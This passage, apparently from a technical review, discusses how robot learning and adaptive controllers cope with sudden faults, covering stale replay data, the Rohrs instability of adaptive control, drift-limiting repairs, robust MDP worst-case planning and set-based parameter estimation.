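Here σ is the noise in one recording, N is the number of recordings, ρ is the share of them that is out of date, and ρ_w is the outdated share of the newest w recordings. If 90,000 of 100,000 recordings are out of date and the newest 10,000 are all valid, the threshold is about 0.01σ. Almost any change would then justify discarding the old data, but in the experiments only a loss of more than 40% of motor strength did.

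The formula therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size. A network has to learn about many states, so 10,000 recordings give a less accurate result than they would for a single number. The researchers also began limiting the data before the fault, so the walker performed worse from the start. In separate runs with half-strength motors, clearing the data once, when the motors changed, gave a return of 425, compared with 288 for limiting it continuously and 220 for keeping everything.

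Stale data harms some algorithms more than others. TD-MPC2, another model-based method, kept its return near 800 after a motor failure even with all the old data. Discarding that data raised the return by only 8, well within the variation between runs.

A robot would also have to decide for itself whether to discard its old data. In all five runs where the motors permanently dropped to half strength, Yang and colleagues' detector found the change one episode after it happened, but their selection rule chose the better strategy in only three. Across 24 recorded histories the rule chose correctly in 19, although it had the advantage of seeing each history in full. A model with a context encoder might avoid the decision by treating the old recordings as examples of a different context, but neither study tested one.

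### How adaptation can make a controller unstable

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that the model had the right structure and only its parameter values were unknown. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed how these controllers could fail without that assumption. Every real machine has fast dynamics that its model leaves out, such as vibrations in a flexible part, and is subject to small disturbances that nobody measures.

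The trouble starts in the rule that updates the controller's gain k, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. In simplified form, the rule is

rate of change of k = γ × w × e

where e is the error, w is a measured signal and γ is the speed of adaptation. Suppose a vibration adds a sine wave of the same frequency to both signals, with amplitude A in e and C in w. Their product has an average of ½AC cos φ, where φ is the phase difference between the waves. The vibration averages to zero, but its effect on k does not. With A = 0.1, C = 1, γ = 1 and φ = 0, k rises by 0.05 every second, or 3 every minute.

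As k grows, the controller reacts more strongly until it excites the fast dynamics missing from its model. The machine's response lags behind the controller's corrections, and once the lag reaches half a cycle, each correction strengthens the vibration it should suppress. A command that oscillates at certain frequencies can start this process, and so can an unmeasured disturbance at any frequency, even a constant one. Rohrs and colleagues call part of this argument heuristic and support it with simulations.

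In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the algorithms could not be used for practical adaptive control. In the 1985 version, they limited this claim to algorithms implemented exactly as published and accepted that sufficient excitation might prevent some of the failures. They also warned that excitation would not always help, because the signals that destabilised the controllers were themselves exciting. A robot's test movements should therefore be mostly slow, which makes them less likely to excite the fast dynamics.

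Later work repaired much of this by limiting how far the parameters can drift. One repair, σ-modification, adds a term that constantly pulls k back towards zero:

rate of change of k = γ × w × e − σk

With σ = 0.1, the drift in the example stops at k = 0.5, but *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) explains that the controller no longer gives a reliable estimate of the true parameter. Some error also remains, and the designer cannot calculate it in advance because it depends on that unknown parameter.

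Another repair, projection, keeps the parameters inside a fixed range. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that it keeps single-state systems, the simplest kind, bounded for any command. Their proof covers the unmodelled dynamics in Rohrs and colleagues' example. Many earlier repairs worked only near the desired motion or relied on persistent excitation. However, a bounded system can still perform badly, and a robot with a dozen joints and changing ground contacts is much more complex than a single-state system.

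GrBAL's reset also limits drift, but it does not guarantee stability. Neural-Fly has a stability proof, but it adapts only its linear coefficients. Stability is much harder to prove when every weight in a network can change.

### What does planning for the worst case guarantee?

A robust Markov decision process deals with uncertain physics without adaptation. It replaces the single transition law with a set of possible laws, and the robot chooses the policy with the best return under the worst of them:

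maximise over π: min over p in the set, of the return of π under p

In the earlier example, the fast gait earns 10 on a healthy robot and 3 with a failed leg, while the slow gait earns 6 and 5. The robust choice is the slow gait, because it earns at least 5 either way. But if the leg fails in only 1% of trials, choosing the slow gait lowers the average return from 9.93 to 5.99. A robot that maximised its average return would choose the slow gait only if the leg failed in more than two thirds of trials.

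The usual algorithms are even more cautious. To keep the calculation manageable, they find the worst law separately for each state and action, so the imagined robot can have a different broken leg at every step. Keeping one law for the whole trajectory makes the problem much harder to solve in general. EPOpt, a training method that Harrison and colleagues describe, is less cautious. It draws physical conditions at random and optimises the policy for the fraction in which it performs worst.

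Adaptation can reduce the performance lost to caution by shrinking the set of possible parameter values. Naveed and colleagues remove every value that the measurements rule out, then plan safely for those that remain. If the disturbance stays within its known limit and the parameters don't change, the true value always stays in the set.

A sudden fault breaks this guarantee. Suppose healthy movement has narrowed the range for a motor's strength to between 0.9 and 1.1, with disturbances of up to 0.1 as before. If the strength drops to 0.5, a push of 1 moves the robot 0.5, which implies a strength between 0.4 and 0.6. No value fits both ranges, so the robot can detect the change. But if the strength drops only to 0.85, the same push implies a range of 0.75 to 0.95. This overlaps the earlier range, so the robot misses the fault and narrows its set to between 0.9 and 0.95, which excludes the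 true value.

Naveed and colleagues also offer a probabilistic version, which tests a plan on randomly sampled parameters and disturbances. As a rough guide, if 299 independent trials are all safe, one can be 95% confident that the risk of failure is below 1%. That figure applies only to the conditions sampled, so it does not cover a fault that the designer left out.

To extend such guarantees to a neural dynamics model, the designer would need a reliable limit on its prediction error in every state the robot might reach. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can't provide that limit, since it may stay low after a leg fails. Without that limit, the designer can still restrict the adapting model, for example by letting a simpler controller with a known safe range override it.
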